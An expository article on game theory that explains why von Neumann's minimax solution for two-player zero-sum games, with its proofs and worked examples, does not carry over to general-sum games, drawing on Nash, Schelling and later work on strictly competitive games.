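# Why minimax solutions of zero-sum games do not carry over to general-sum games

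## Games, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose, such as card players, firms setting prices or governments in a dispute. Its first major result concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins what the other loses. The minimax theorem of 1928 shows that each of these games has a single value, and that each player has a strategy that secures this value on average against any opponent. Most disputes outside card games are not zero-sum. Two firms in a price war want each other's customers, but both would be better off if the war stopped. In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs can be related in any way. The usual solution for these games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

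### Players, actions and payoffs

In a game, each player chooses from their own set of actions. The combination of chosen actions is the outcome, and it determines each player's payoff, a number that the player tries to maximize. A cost is a payoff with the sign reversed. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined a finite game this way, with a finite set of actions for each player and a function that gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In a game with two players, Row and Column, A(i, j) is Row's payoff and B(i, j) is Column's when Row takes action i and Column takes action j.

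Two small games make the notation concrete. In each cell the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| Zero-sum game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, −3 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −2, 2 | 1, −1 |

A game is zero-sum if the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. With two players, this means B(i, j) = −A(i, j), so Row's payoffs alone describe the whole game.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
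|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare without knowing the other's choice. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and each gets a payoff of 4. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other catches a hare worth 3. If both hunt hares, they get in each other's way and each gets 2.

An action in such a table can be a complete plan for playing a game. In *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games"), von Neumann (1928) treated a strategy as a plan that settles in advance what a player will do in every situation the game could produce. Kjeldsen (2001) retraces the steps of this reduction in a historical study, *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. A game with many moves becomes one simultaneous choice of plans, because each plan already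 contains the player's reactions to whatever the others do. Von Neumann also removed chance events, such as dice rolls and card shuffles, by replacing each payoff with its average over them. Even chess therefore fits a table with one row for each of one player's plans and one column for each of the other's, though the table is too large to write down.

### Mixed strategies and equilibrium

In the zero-sum game, a Column who can foresee Top will answer with Right, and Row loses 1. A Column who can foresee Bottom will answer with Left, and Row loses 2. Row can escape this by choosing at random. A mixed strategy x is a probability distribution over a player's actions:

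x(i) ≥ 0 for every action i, and the x(i) sum to 1.

Von Neumann pictured the player drawing a numbered lot from an urn whose proportions the player has set. A pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. If Row plays x and Column plays y, independently of each other, Row's expected payoff is the average of the table's entries, weighted by how often each cell comes up:

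A(x, y) = Σ x(i) y(j) A(i, j), summed over all i and j.

Column's expected payoff B(x, y) has the same form. If each player chooses an action by tossing a fair coin, every cell has probability one quarter. Row then expects (3 − 1 − 2 + 1)/4 = 0.25 in the zero-sum game, and each hunter expects (4 + 0 + 3 + 2)/4 = 2.25 in the stag hunt.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others. Row's strategy x is a best response to y when

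A(x, y) ≥ A(x′, y) for every strategy x′ open to Row.

Suppose that Column chooses by tossing a fair coin in the zero-sum game. Row's average payoff is then 1 from Top and −0.5 from Bottom, so Top is the best response, and any mixture of the two gives a payoff in between. In general, the payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of its actions, so no mixture can do better than the best single action. Nash used this fact to derive a test for solving small games by hand. A mixed strategy is a best response only if every action it uses is itself a best response, so all of those actions must have the same average payoff.

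A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. For two players it is a pair (x\*, y\*) with

A(x\*, y\*) ≥ A(x, y\*) for every x, and B(x\*, y\*) ≥ B(x\*, y) for every y.

In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) describe a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies such that, if all the players announced theirs at the same time, nobody would want to reconsider. They also explain it in terms of advice. If an adviser recommends a strategy to every player and the recommendations are not an equilibrium, at least one player has received bad advice, even if all the others follow theirs. Both readings hold the other players' strategies fixed. An equilibrium strategy does not generally guarantee a player's payoff if someone else deviates.

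Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. The proof defines a rule for adjusting any set of mixed strategies, one for each player. For each action, the rule calculates how much the player would gain by switching to it while everyone else's strategy stays the same, counting a loss as zero. It then adds these gains to the probabilities of the corresponding actions and rescales each player's probabilities to sum to 1. This rule is a continuous map from the space of strategies into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged, though the theorem gives no method for finding it. At this fixed point, each player uses at least one action that pays no more than the player's current average, so the gain from switching to it is zero. If any of the player's other actions had a positive gain, rescaling would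 reduce this action's probability. Since its probability does not change, all the gains are zero, and the strategies form an equilibrium.

### Guarantees and punishments

A best response requires a forecast of what the other player will do. A player without one can ask for a guarantee instead. Row's maximin strategy makes the worst-case expected payoff as large as possible; it is

the x that maximises min over y of A(x, y).

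The security level is the expected payoff that this strategy guarantees:

max over x of min over y of A(x, y).

The course slides *Maxmin Strategies*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, call a player's maxmin value the safety level. They define the worst case as the one where the other players happen to choose whatever does that player the most harm. The calculation ignores whether the others would want to do that harm. In the zero-sum game, Top guarantees Row only −1 and Bottom only −2. Tossing a fair coin between them yields 0.5 on average against Left and 0 against Right, so it guarantees an average of 0, and another mixture guarantees more.

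A punishing strategy turns the calculation on the opponent. It makes the opponent's best attainable payoff as small as possible, even if the opponent sees it coming. Row's punishing strategy against Column is

the x that minimises max over y of B(x, y).

Much of the literature calls the punishing strategy the minimax strategy, which is easily confused with the maximin strategy. Row needs only Row's own payoffs, table A, to find a maximin strategy, and only Column's payoffs, table B, to find a punishing one. Finding an equilibrium generally takes both tables. In a two-player zero-sum game, one table is enough for all three, because B is A with the signs reversed.

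### From shared payoffs to opposed ones

Two-player games lie on a spectrum from common-payoff games, in which both players receive the same payoff in every outcome (B = A), to zero-sum games (B = −A). The economist Thomas Schelling argued for this arrangement in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, objecting that sorting games into zero-sum and nonzero-sum hides the case opposite to pure conflict (Schelling, 1980). He instead plotted each outcome as a point whose coordinates are the two payoffs. The outcomes of a pure-conflict game lie on a downward-sloping line, and those of a pure common-interest game lie on an upward-sloping line. In a mixed game, the line through some pair of outcomes slopes downward and the line through another pair slopes upward.

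The four outcomes of the zero-sum game, (3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−2, 2), all lie on one descending line, because whatever one player gains the other loses. In the stag hunt, the players' interests conflict only in part. Both hunters gain in moving from (2, 2) to (4, 4), but in moving from (0, 3) to (3, 0) Row gains exactly what Column loses.

A game's payoffs determine where it falls between pure conflict and pure coordination, so games with the same actions can fall anywhere in that range. Schelling showed this with Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty, who are on separate trains, out of contact, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is zero-sum. If both receive a reward for getting off at the same station, whichever it is, the game is one of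 pure coordination. In a third version, both gain by meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at the other. Schelling called games like this mixed-motive games. The term describes the relation between the players, who are both partners and rivals, and doesn't imply that either is unsure what they want.

The line is a simplification, because general-sum games include not only the special cases at its two ends and the games between them, but also many that lie nowhere near it. For instance, Column might receive 1 for Left and 0 for Right whatever Row does. Column is then neither Row's partner nor Row's opponent, and may help or hurt Row by accident. LaValle (2020), in *Nonzero-Sum Games*, a section of a textbook on planning, adds that dropping the zero-sum condition allows any degree of conflict and any number of players, since the players no longer have to oppose one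 another.

When people speak of "conflicting objectives", they usually mean partial conflict. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for that year's economics prize, credits Schelling with the observation that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflicting and common interests. Its main example is a territorial dispute between two countries. Each would like to take the land by mobilising while the other holds back, but if both mobilise, war becomes likely, and war is the worst outcome for both. Haggling over a price has the same structure, because buyer and seller disagree about the terms but both prefer some deal to none.

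Schelling pointed out that a zero-sum contest is no longer zero-sum if a player can threaten extra damage or offer compensation for giving way. The threatened or promised outcomes then belong in the diagram too, and they lie off the descending line. Whether a contest is zero-sum therefore depends on every outcome the players could bring about, including those outside the official rules.

### From von Neumann to Nash

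Émile Borel wrote about games of strategy in the early 1920s but did not prove a minimax theorem. Von Neumann's 1928 paper considered zero-sum games with any number of players and solved the two-player case. In that case, one player can secure at least the max-min, and the other can hold that player to at most the min-max. Von Neumann proved that the two values are equal when players can use mixed strategies. In 1944, he and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which analyzed games with more players in terms of the coalitions they might form. John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), written while he was a graduate student at Princeton, defined equilibrium for any finite game, with no condition on how the players' payoffs relate. His longer 1951 paper developed the theory for players who act without communicating or forming coalitions.

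Nash presented the equilibrium as a generalisation of the zero-sum solution. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of what von Neumann and Morgenstern had called good strategies. Nash ended his 1950 note by observing that any two equilibria of such a game give each player the same expected payoff, but that "this need not occur in general".

In a guessing game of Schelling's, one person names a card from a deck of fifty-two and another tries to guess it. If the first wants to avoid detection, naming a card at random is excellent play, because it holds the guesser to one chance in fifty-two. If both win when the guess is right, the same strategy is poor, because it still gives them only one chance in fifty-two and they could do better by thinking of a conspicuous card. People are good at this kind of coordination. Schelling reports that when people had to name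 the same positive number as everyone else, the most common choice was 1.

The players, cards and possible choices in this example are the same as before, but the payoffs have changed. Zero-sum theory provided a value that both sides could enforce, strategies that were both safe and in equilibrium, and a practical way to compute them. Which of these results still hold when the players' payoffs are not exact opposites?

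## Why minimax solves a two-player zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player plans for the worst case, they reach an equilibrium without having to predict each other's play. The proofs of this result and its consequences all replace Column's payoff B with −A at some point. The labels (Z1) to (Z6) mark the lines that do so, which fail when the players' payoffs are not opposites.

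### Solving a two-by-two game

In the running zero-sum game, Row's payoffs are 3 and −1 in the top row and −2 and 1 in the bottom row. *6.891 Games, Decision, and Computation* (Daskalakis, 2015) uses the same table for an election in which two candidates each choose a campaign theme and the entries are millions of voters won or lost.

If Row commits first to a single action, the most it can guarantee is −1, by playing Top. If Column commits first instead, Row can get 3 against Left and 1 against Right, so Column chooses Right and Row gets 1. The two payoffs differ because the table has no saddle point, a cell that is the lowest entry in its row and the highest in its column.

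Mixed strategies close the gap. If Row plays Top with probability p, Row's average payoff is

against Left: 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2
against Right: −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p.

The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 3/7. Row then expects 1/7 against either column. Now let Column play Left with probability q. Top pays Row 4q − 1 and Bottom pays Row 1 − 3q, so

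Column's own payoff is −(4q − 1) against Top and −(1 − 3q) against Bottom. (Z1)

To make the worse of these as large as possible, Column must minimize the larger of 4q − 1 and 1 − 3q. They are equal at q = 2/7, where Row's expected payoff is again 1/7. Row's maximin strategy is therefore (3/7, 4/7), Column's is (2/7, 5/7), and the value is 1/7. The two strategies also form a Nash equilibrium, since each makes the other player's two actions equally good, so neither player gains by switching. Daskalakis remarks that there was no reason to expect this, because each player did a pessimistic calculation without guessing what the other would do.

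The same steps solve any table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, provided that it has no saddle point. With D = a − b − c + d,

p = (d − c)/D, q = (d − b)/D, value = (ad − bc)/D.

A two-by-two table has no saddle point exactly when both entries on one diagonal are larger than both entries on the other, as 3 and 1 are larger than −1 and −2. If there is a saddle point, its entry is the value, and the formula can give wrong results. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) gives a table with rows (2, 3) and (1, 0). Its saddle point is the 2, but the formula yields a value of 3/2 and q = 3/2, which is too large to be a probability.

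Karlin and Peres also interpret the value as a price. In their game Pick-a-Hand, Hider holds either one coin in the left hand or two in the right, and Chooser picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it. The formula gives a value of 2/3 of a coin, so Hider needs to be paid at least that much to take part, and Chooser should be willing to pay any lower price. Chooser's best strategy is to pick the left hand with probability 2/3.

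In larger games, players may leave some actions unused, and equalizing payoffs works only among the actions they use. In another of Karlin and Peres's games, each player writes down a whole number from 1 to n. A player whose number is exactly one higher than the opponent's wins $1, and a player whose number is higher by two or more loses $2. However large n is, the best strategy uses only 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Finding which actions to use in an arbitrary payoff table takes a more general method.

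### The minimax theorem and its proof

Von Neumann's theorem covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions:

max over x of min over y of A(x, y) = min over y of max over x of A(x, y).

The left side is Row's security level, and the right side is the most Row can get against Column's punishing strategy. The left side can't exceed the right, because a payoff that Row can guarantee must hold against that strategy too. The hard part is proving that they are equal.

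The standard proof uses linear programming, the maximization or minimization of a linear expression under linear constraints. A mixed strategy guarantees Row a payoff z if it averages at least z against each single column, because Column's mixtures only average these results. Row's problem is therefore to

maximize z subject to Σ x(i) A(i, j) ≥ z for every column j,

where x is a probability distribution. Column's problem has the same form, but with Column's own payoffs:

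maximize w subject to Σ y(j) B(i, j) ≥ w for every row i,

where y is a probability distribution. So far, the two problems have nothing to do with each other, since one contains only A and the other only B. In a zero-sum game we can put −A in place of B and write t for −w, and Column's problem becomes

minimize t subject to Σ y(j) A(i, j) ≤ t for every row i. (Z2)

This is the dual of Row's program. The dual of a maximization problem is the search for the lowest ceiling on its answer that can be proved by combining its constraints. To find it here, multiply Row's constraint for each column j by a weight y(j) ≥ 0, with the weights summing to 1, and add up the results:

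z ≤ Σ x(i) [Σ y(j) A(i, j)].

The right side is an average of the bracketed numbers, one for each row. If none of them exceeds t, then z can't exceed t either, whatever x Row chooses. So the weights that prove an upper bound of t are a mixed strategy with which Column can hold Row to at most t, and program (Z2) finds the lowest such bound.

In the running game, Row's constraints are 3x(1) − 2x(2) ≥ z and −x(1) + x(2) ≥ z. Multiplying the first by 2/7 and the second by 5/7 and adding them gives (x(1) + x(2))/7 ≥ z, or 1/7 ≥ z, since x(1) + x(2) = 1. The weights 2/7 and 5/7 are Column's optimal strategy, so that strategy also proves that Row can't guarantee more than 1/7.

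By the strong duality theorem, if a linear program and its dual both have solutions that satisfy their constraints, their best values are equal. Both do here, because any mixture for Row satisfies Row's constraints if z is low enough, and any mixture for Column satisfies Column's if t is high enough. The highest z therefore equals the lowest t. This number, v, is the value of the game. Row's security level is v and Column's is −v.

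The equation involves only table A, so it holds for Row's payoffs in any two-player game, whatever Column's payoffs are. Under (Z2), Column solves the problem on the right side by maximizing its own payoff. Without (Z2), the right side is only the level to which Column could hold Row by choosing a punishing strategy, and Column may have no reason to choose one. This step also requires exactly two players, because with three, one player's loss could be a gain for either of the other two.

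The proof also gives a way to compute the solution. Row's program has one main constraint for each of Column's actions, and a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the table. *Equilibrium Computation* (Singh and de Raaij, 2026) contrasts this with the general problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, for which researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

The link between games and linear programs dates to October 1947, when George Dantzig described linear programming, which he was developing, to von Neumann. According to Dantzig's account, reproduced in *Setting and equilibria* (Farina, 2024), von Neumann responded by talking for an hour and a half about the theory of duality and conjectured that the two problems were equivalent. The proof above gives one direction. Dantzig published an argument for the other in 1951, but it needed an extra assumption about the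 game's solution. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) shows that this assumption is strong enough to prove duality without using the game. Ilan Adler gave a complete argument in 2013, so an efficient method for either problem yields one for the other.

### Four consequences

All four consequences concern the two conditions for an equilibrium (x\*, y\*), which are A(x, y\*) ≤ A(x\*, y\*) for every x and B(x\*, y) ≤ B(x\*, y\*) for every y. Putting −A in place of B reverses the second inequality, and the two conditions join into one:

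A(x, y\*) ≤ A(x\*, y\*) ≤ A(x\*, y) for every x and y. (Z3)

An equilibrium of a zero-sum game is thus a saddle point in mixed strategies, and every such saddle point is an equilibrium.

The first consequence is that all equilibria have the same payoffs. Let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria. Then

A(x, y) ≤ A(x, y′) ≤ A(x′, y′) ≤ A(x′, y) ≤ A(x, y).

The first and third steps come from Column's half of (Z3), and the second and fourth from Row's. The chain starts and ends with the same term, so all its terms are equal. Row's payoff is therefore the same in both equilibria. Column's payoff is the negative of Row's, so it is also the same in both.

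Second, the equilibrium strategies are exactly the maximin strategies. If (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium, the right half of (Z3) shows that x\* guarantees Row at least A(x\*, y\*). The left half shows that no strategy earns Row more than that against y\*, so none can guarantee more. So x\* is a maximin strategy, and the same argument with signs reversed applies to y\*. (Z3) also gives another proof of the minimax theorem, which Singh and de Raaij use. An equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem, and (Z3) then makes the two sides of von Neumann's equation equal. Unlike the duality proof, this one gives no way to find the strategies.

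For the converse, let Row and Column each work out a maximin strategy, x° and y°, without consulting the other. Row's strategy guarantees a payoff of at least v. Column's guarantees Column at least −v, which means that

A(x, y°) ≤ v for every x. (Z4)

When Row plays x° and Column plays y°, Row gets at least v and at most v, so exactly v. Row can't do better against y°, by (Z4), and Column can't push Row below v against x°, so the pair is an equilibrium.

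The third consequence is interchangeability. Whether a strategy is maximin doesn't depend on the opponent's choice, so any maximin strategy of Row's forms an equilibrium with any maximin strategy of Column's. The players therefore don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play. Daskalakis calls this corollary "Anything Goes". The argument uses opposed payoffs only through (Z4).

In a game from Karlin and Peres, a submarine occupies two adjacent squares of a three-by-three grid, and a bomber who can't see it drops one bomb. The bomber's best strategy is to pick one of the four middle-of-side squares at random. Every possible position of the submarine covers exactly one of these squares, so the chance of a hit is always 1/4. The submarine's captain has many best strategies, such as choosing at random among any four positions that don't overlap. One bomb can hit at most one of the four, so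 the chance of a hit is at most 1/4. The captain can use any such set, and the bomber doesn't need to know which.

The fourth consequence concerns players who receive advice. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of actions from a joint distribution μ that both players know, and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the advice. In rock-paper-scissors, a mediator might always advise both players to make the same throw, with each of the three equally likely, so every round is a tie. A player who commits to rock in advance gains nothing on average, because the opponent still makes each throw a third of the time. The condition is weak because it ignores deviations made after hearing the advice, and a player told "rock" would gain by switching to paper. Taken separately,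 each player's throws are uniformly random, and uniform play is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, shows that this always happens in two-player zero-sum games. Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average behaviour under μ, that is, how often each of them takes each action, and let A(μ) and B(μ) be their expected payoffs when both follow the advice. A player who commits in advance faces only the other's average behaviour, so the definition amounts to

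A(x, ȳ) ≤ A(μ) for every x, and B(x̄, y) ≤ B(μ) for every y.

With −A in place of B, the second condition becomes

A(μ) ≤ A(x̄, y) for every y. (Z5)

Taking x = x̄ and y = ȳ in these inequalities gives A(x̄, ȳ) ≤ A(μ) ≤ A(x̄, ȳ), so Row earns the same when both players follow the advice as when they use their average strategies independently. Replacing A(μ) with A(x̄, ȳ) turns the inequalities into (Z3), so (x̄, ȳ) is a Nash equilibrium. MacQueen also proves an approximate version. If neither player can gain more than ε by ignoring the advice, neither can gain more than 2ε by departing from the average strategies. Learning methods rely on this version because they usually reach such a distribution only approximately.

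### Announcing a strategy

Row loses nothing by announcing a maximin strategy before play, as long as the action that Row draws from it stays secret. In the running game, a Row who announces (3/7, 4/7) still expects 1/7 whatever Column does. The guarantee itself would hold against any opponent with any payoffs. Opposed payoffs are what ensure that secrecy could not have earned Row more:

Column maximizes Column's own guarantee by holding Row to v, and needs no announcement to do it. (Z6)

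As Singh and de Raaij put it, it doesn't matter which player commits to a mixed strategy first. Secrecy can still help against a careless opponent. If the submarine's captain always includes a corner square, a bomber who aims at the centre never scores a hit, but would stop aiming there if the captain announced this strategy.

### Zero-sum games without a value

Without mixed strategies, the two sides of von Neumann's equation can differ, as −1 and 1 do in the running game. They can also differ when players may mix but have infinitely many actions. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a simple example in 1957. Row and Column each name a number from 0 to 1. Column wins 1 from Row if Column's number is higher by less than 1/2. Row wins 1 from Column if Column's number is lower, or higher by more than 1/2. Nobody pays if the numbers are equal or Column's is exactly 1/2 higher.

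*Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) sets out the solution. Row can guarantee an average payoff of at most 1/3, for example by naming 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. Column can hold Row's average to 3/7 but no lower, by naming 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Neither player can enforce an average between 1/3 and 3/7, so the game has no value. This happens because the payoffs jump. Against Column's strategy, Row averages only 1/7 by naming exactly 1/2 but 3/7 by naming 0.49, which loses to 1/2 but beats both 1/4 and 1. Row wants to be as close to 1/2 as possible while staying below it, but there is no closest number below 1/2. If the payoffs vary continuously with the two numbers, the game has a value.

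If the players must choose from a finite grid of evenly spaced numbers, von Neumann's theorem applies and the game has a value, but this doesn't settle what the infinite game is worth. Aspect and Ewerhart find that the value is 2/5, which lies between 1/3 and 3/7, when the grid has an even number of steps, four or more. With an odd number of steps, no two grid points are exactly 1/2 apart, so the rule for choices 1/2 apart needs adapting. The value is then 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 or 1/2, depending on whether and how they adapt the rule, however fine the grid. A value of 1/2 is more than Row could get in the infinite game against Column's best strategy.

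## What a single opposed payoff assumes about goals

Each step labelled (Z1) to (Z6) replaces Column's payoff B with −A. The rules of a card game played for money justify this, because the winner collects exactly what the loser pays. In a model of a dispute, the same substitution assumes that the two sides want exactly opposite things, which is often false.

In a differential game, several players steer one system over time, as a pursuer and an evader do in a chase. Most work on these games before Starr's *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (1969) used a single performance index, a number such as the final distance between the two, which one player minimizes and the other maximizes. This index models "total conflict" and leaves no room for mutual interest, which matters in economic disputes and even in some military ones. Starr instead gave each player a separate cost criterion to minimize,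 but granted that zero-sum games are much simpler to think about and analyze.

A model with a single opposed payoff assumes that there are two sides, that their goals are perfectly opposed, that each side acts as one agent with one goal, that no outcome is better for both sides than another, and that each player's payoff can be worked out from the other's. These assumptions overlap, but ordinary disputes violate them in different ways, which lead to different mistakes.

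### Where the assumptions fail

Suppose two shops on the same street compete for customers, and one runs a campaign that costs the other $1,000 in sales. If $400 of that goes to an out-of-town supermarket, the campaign brings in only $600. A zero-sum model of the two shops counts the rival's whole loss as a gain, so it overstates the campaign's value. The number of sides matters in general-sum models too. In the standard bargaining model of war, two well-informed states that can commit to a deal always have some agreement that both prefer to fighting. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) shows that this result depends on there being exactly two parties, and that war can be an equilibrium with three.

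Goals can differ without being opposed. Other drivers on a commuter's route mostly want to get home, and they slow the commuter down only by accident. A commuter who treats them as opponents has to plan for the worst they could do, which is to ram the car, so the only safe strategy is to stay at home. Starr remarks that a player's worst-case cost is infinite in some reasonable games. Players who prepare for the worst will probably incur much lower costs than they feared, because their rivals are trying to minimize their own costs.

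One side's loss also need not be an equal gain for the other. Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, considers an attack on an enemy's fuel supplies that leaves civilians without enough heating. The enemy government may be distressed that children are cold and sick, but the attacker is unlikely to be equally pleased. An analyst who counts the enemy's whole loss as the attacker's gain will therefore overvalue the attack.

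A side may also contain people with different goals. When an estate agent sells a house for a 1% commission, an extra $10,000 on the price is worth $9,900 to the owner but only $100 to the agent, who may prefer a quick sale. A model that treats "the seller" as one player who wants the highest price will overestimate how hard that side bargains. Schelling finds the same problem in battle, where soldiers value their own lives. Tank units could usefully open fire before the enemy was in range, because soldiers who duck to protect themselves are temporarily unable to fight. People within a nation can also have conflicting goals, as the generals' plot against Hitler shows. Even people who share a goal may fail to act as one agent if they cannot coordinate.

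The assumption that no outcome is better for both sides fails whenever a fight is expensive. Suppose two neighbours go to court over a strip of land worth $5,000, each with an even chance of winning and a legal bill of $4,000. Each would lose $1,500 on average, whereas dividing the land would give each $2,500. In a zero-sum model that tracks only who gets the land, a trial and a settlement are both worth $2,500 to each neighbour, so neither has a reason to settle. Schelling argues that ideas such as deterrence, surrender and arms control are meaningless in a zero-sum setting for similar reasons. A threat of mutual damage can't deter anyone if whatever hurts one side helps the other.

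Finally, a player often doesn't know what the other wants. A house buyer may not care whether the move happens in March or June, while the seller may be willing to take $5,000 less for a June date. A buyer who assumes the game is zero-sum has no reason to ask about the date, because a seller whose payoff was the buyer's with the sign reversed wouldn't care about it either.

All the assumptions can still hold for a contest inside a larger dispute. Schelling's examples include enciphering messages, choosing search and evasion routes at random, and dividing scarce ammunition among sites. In these cases each side usually has fixed resources and isn't trying to influence the enemy's intentions. The two sides can also agree to create a zero-sum contest, such as by playing chess for a treasure to avoid fighting over it. Schelling warns that a contest for a later bargaining advantage is hard to call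 zero-sum if the two sides value that advantage differently.

### When a game can be converted

The payoffs in a table can fail to add up to zero just because the players measure them in different units. Starr's test for this in a two-player game is whether, for every pair of outcomes, Row prefers one exactly when Column prefers the other. If so, an analyst can make the game zero-sum by relabelling the payoffs in a way that preserves each player's ranking. Starr advises doing this whenever possible in applications where only the rankings matter, because the zero-sum version is easier to analyze.

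That condition fails once players randomize, a case Starr's report leaves out. The following game is the running zero-sum game with one of Column's payoffs raised from 2 to 12.

| Reversed rankings | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, −3 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −2, 12 | 1, −1 |

Row ranks the four outcomes in exactly the opposite order from Column, so the game passes Starr's test, and changing the 12 back to 2 makes it zero-sum. But if Row tosses a coin while Column plays Left, Row averages 0.5 and Column 4.5. Both prefer that to Top and Right, which pays Row −1 and Column 1. Making the game zero-sum also changes the equilibrium. In the table above, Row has to play Top with probability 13/17 to make Column indifferent, compared with 3/7 in the zero-sum version.

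A strictly competitive game is a two-player game in which whatever one player prefers, the other disprefers, with mixed strategies included in the comparison. For any two pairs of mixed strategies (x, y) and (x′, y′), the differences

A(x, y) − A(x′, y′) and B(x, y) − B(x′, y′)

must have opposite signs or both be zero. Textbooks have often presented these games as a broader class than zero-sum games. In 1987 the game theorist Robert Aumann claimed that they are zero-sum for an appropriate choice of payoff scales, but gave no proof. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), could find no proof anywhere and supplied two. Their theorem is that in every strictly competitive game with finitely many actions

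B(i, j) = −λA(i, j) + μ for every i and j,

where λ is a positive number and μ is any number.

Suppose Row's payoffs A are those of the running game and Column's are 5 − 2A. The four outcomes are (3, −1), (−1, 7), (−2, 9) and (1, 3), and their sums are 2, 6, 7 and 4. If we double Row's payoffs and subtract 5, the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. This doesn't affect Row's choices, because it preserves the order of Row's average payoffs. On Schelling's diagram, the original outcomes lie on a straight line with a slope of −2. The online essay *Zero sum is a misnomer* makes the related point that rescaling preserves a straight line with a negative slope but not a sum of zero.

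The combinatorial proof by Adler and colleagues compares Row's payoffs A with Column's costs, C = −B. In a strictly competitive game, A and C rank all pairs of mixed strategies in the same order, so their maximums fall in the same cells, as do their minimums. Rescale each table to run from 0 to 1. If the tables still differ, choose the cell with the widest gap. Then shift probability gradually from a cell where both tables contain 0 to a cell where both contain 1. At some point, Row's average payoff equals Row's payoff in the chosen cell.

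Row is then indifferent between that mixture and the chosen cell, so Column must be too. The average gap over the mixture therefore equals the gap at the chosen cell, which is the widest. But the mixture puts some probability on the cell where both tables contain 1 and the gap is zero, so its average gap must be smaller than the widest. This is a contradiction, so the rescaled tables are identical.

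*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extends the theorem to games with infinitely many strategies, provided that players can mix them and that expected payoffs average in the usual way. It also notes that a game in which the players rank the pure outcomes in opposite orders generally stops being adversarial when they mix, as the table with the 12 does. Purely competitive games can therefore differ from zero-sum games only in the units and starting points of the players' payoffs.

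### Opposed incentives without opposed payoffs

A wider class of games has the same equilibria as zero-sum games but different payoffs. Suppose two people each have a button that lowers the presser's payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 3.

| Button game | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|
| **Press** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Don't press** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by not pressing, whatever the other does, yet both would gain if both pressed. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by informing on the other but would both be better off if neither did. Subtracting 2 from each player's payoff whenever the other presses doesn't change anyone's incentives, because neither player controls the other's button. In the new game, a player who presses alone gets −1 and the other gets 1, and otherwise both get 0, so the game is zero-sum. Its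 solution correctly predicts that neither will press, but its value of 0 doesn't show that both could have had 2 in the original game.

*Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) introduced the name for this class, and *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) set out the permitted changes. An analyst may multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number and add amounts that depend only on the other player's action without changing the set of equilibria. Strictly competitive games belong to the class, but they allow only a single added constant, so they also keep the opposition between the players' payoffs.

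Contests for a prize have the same structure. Each contestant's payoff is the chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of effort. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, show that these games have the same incentives as zero-sum games. With two players, the conversion adds the other player's spending to each player's payoff and subtracts half the value of the prize. Suppose that two firms lobby for a contract worth $100,000 and that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In equilibrium each spends $25,000 and expects a net gain of $25,000. Equilibrium spending is the same in the zero-sum version. If both firms cut their spending to $1,000, each would expect a net gain of $49,000 in the original game, but neither firm's payoff would change in the zero-sum version.

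### Splitting a game into shared and opposed parts

Any two-player game is the sum of a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. If Row's payoff is A and Column's is B, the shared part pays each player the average, (A + B)/2, and the opposed part pays Row (A − B)/2 and Column (B − A)/2. In the stag hunt below, each entry shows Row's payoff as the shared part plus the opposed part.

| Stag hunt, Row's payoff | Stag | Hare |
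|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 + 0 | 1.5 − 1.5 |
| **Hare** | 1.5 + 1.5 | 2 + 0 |

Column's payoff is the shared part minus the opposed part, so when Row hunts the stag alone, Row gets 0 and Column gets 3.

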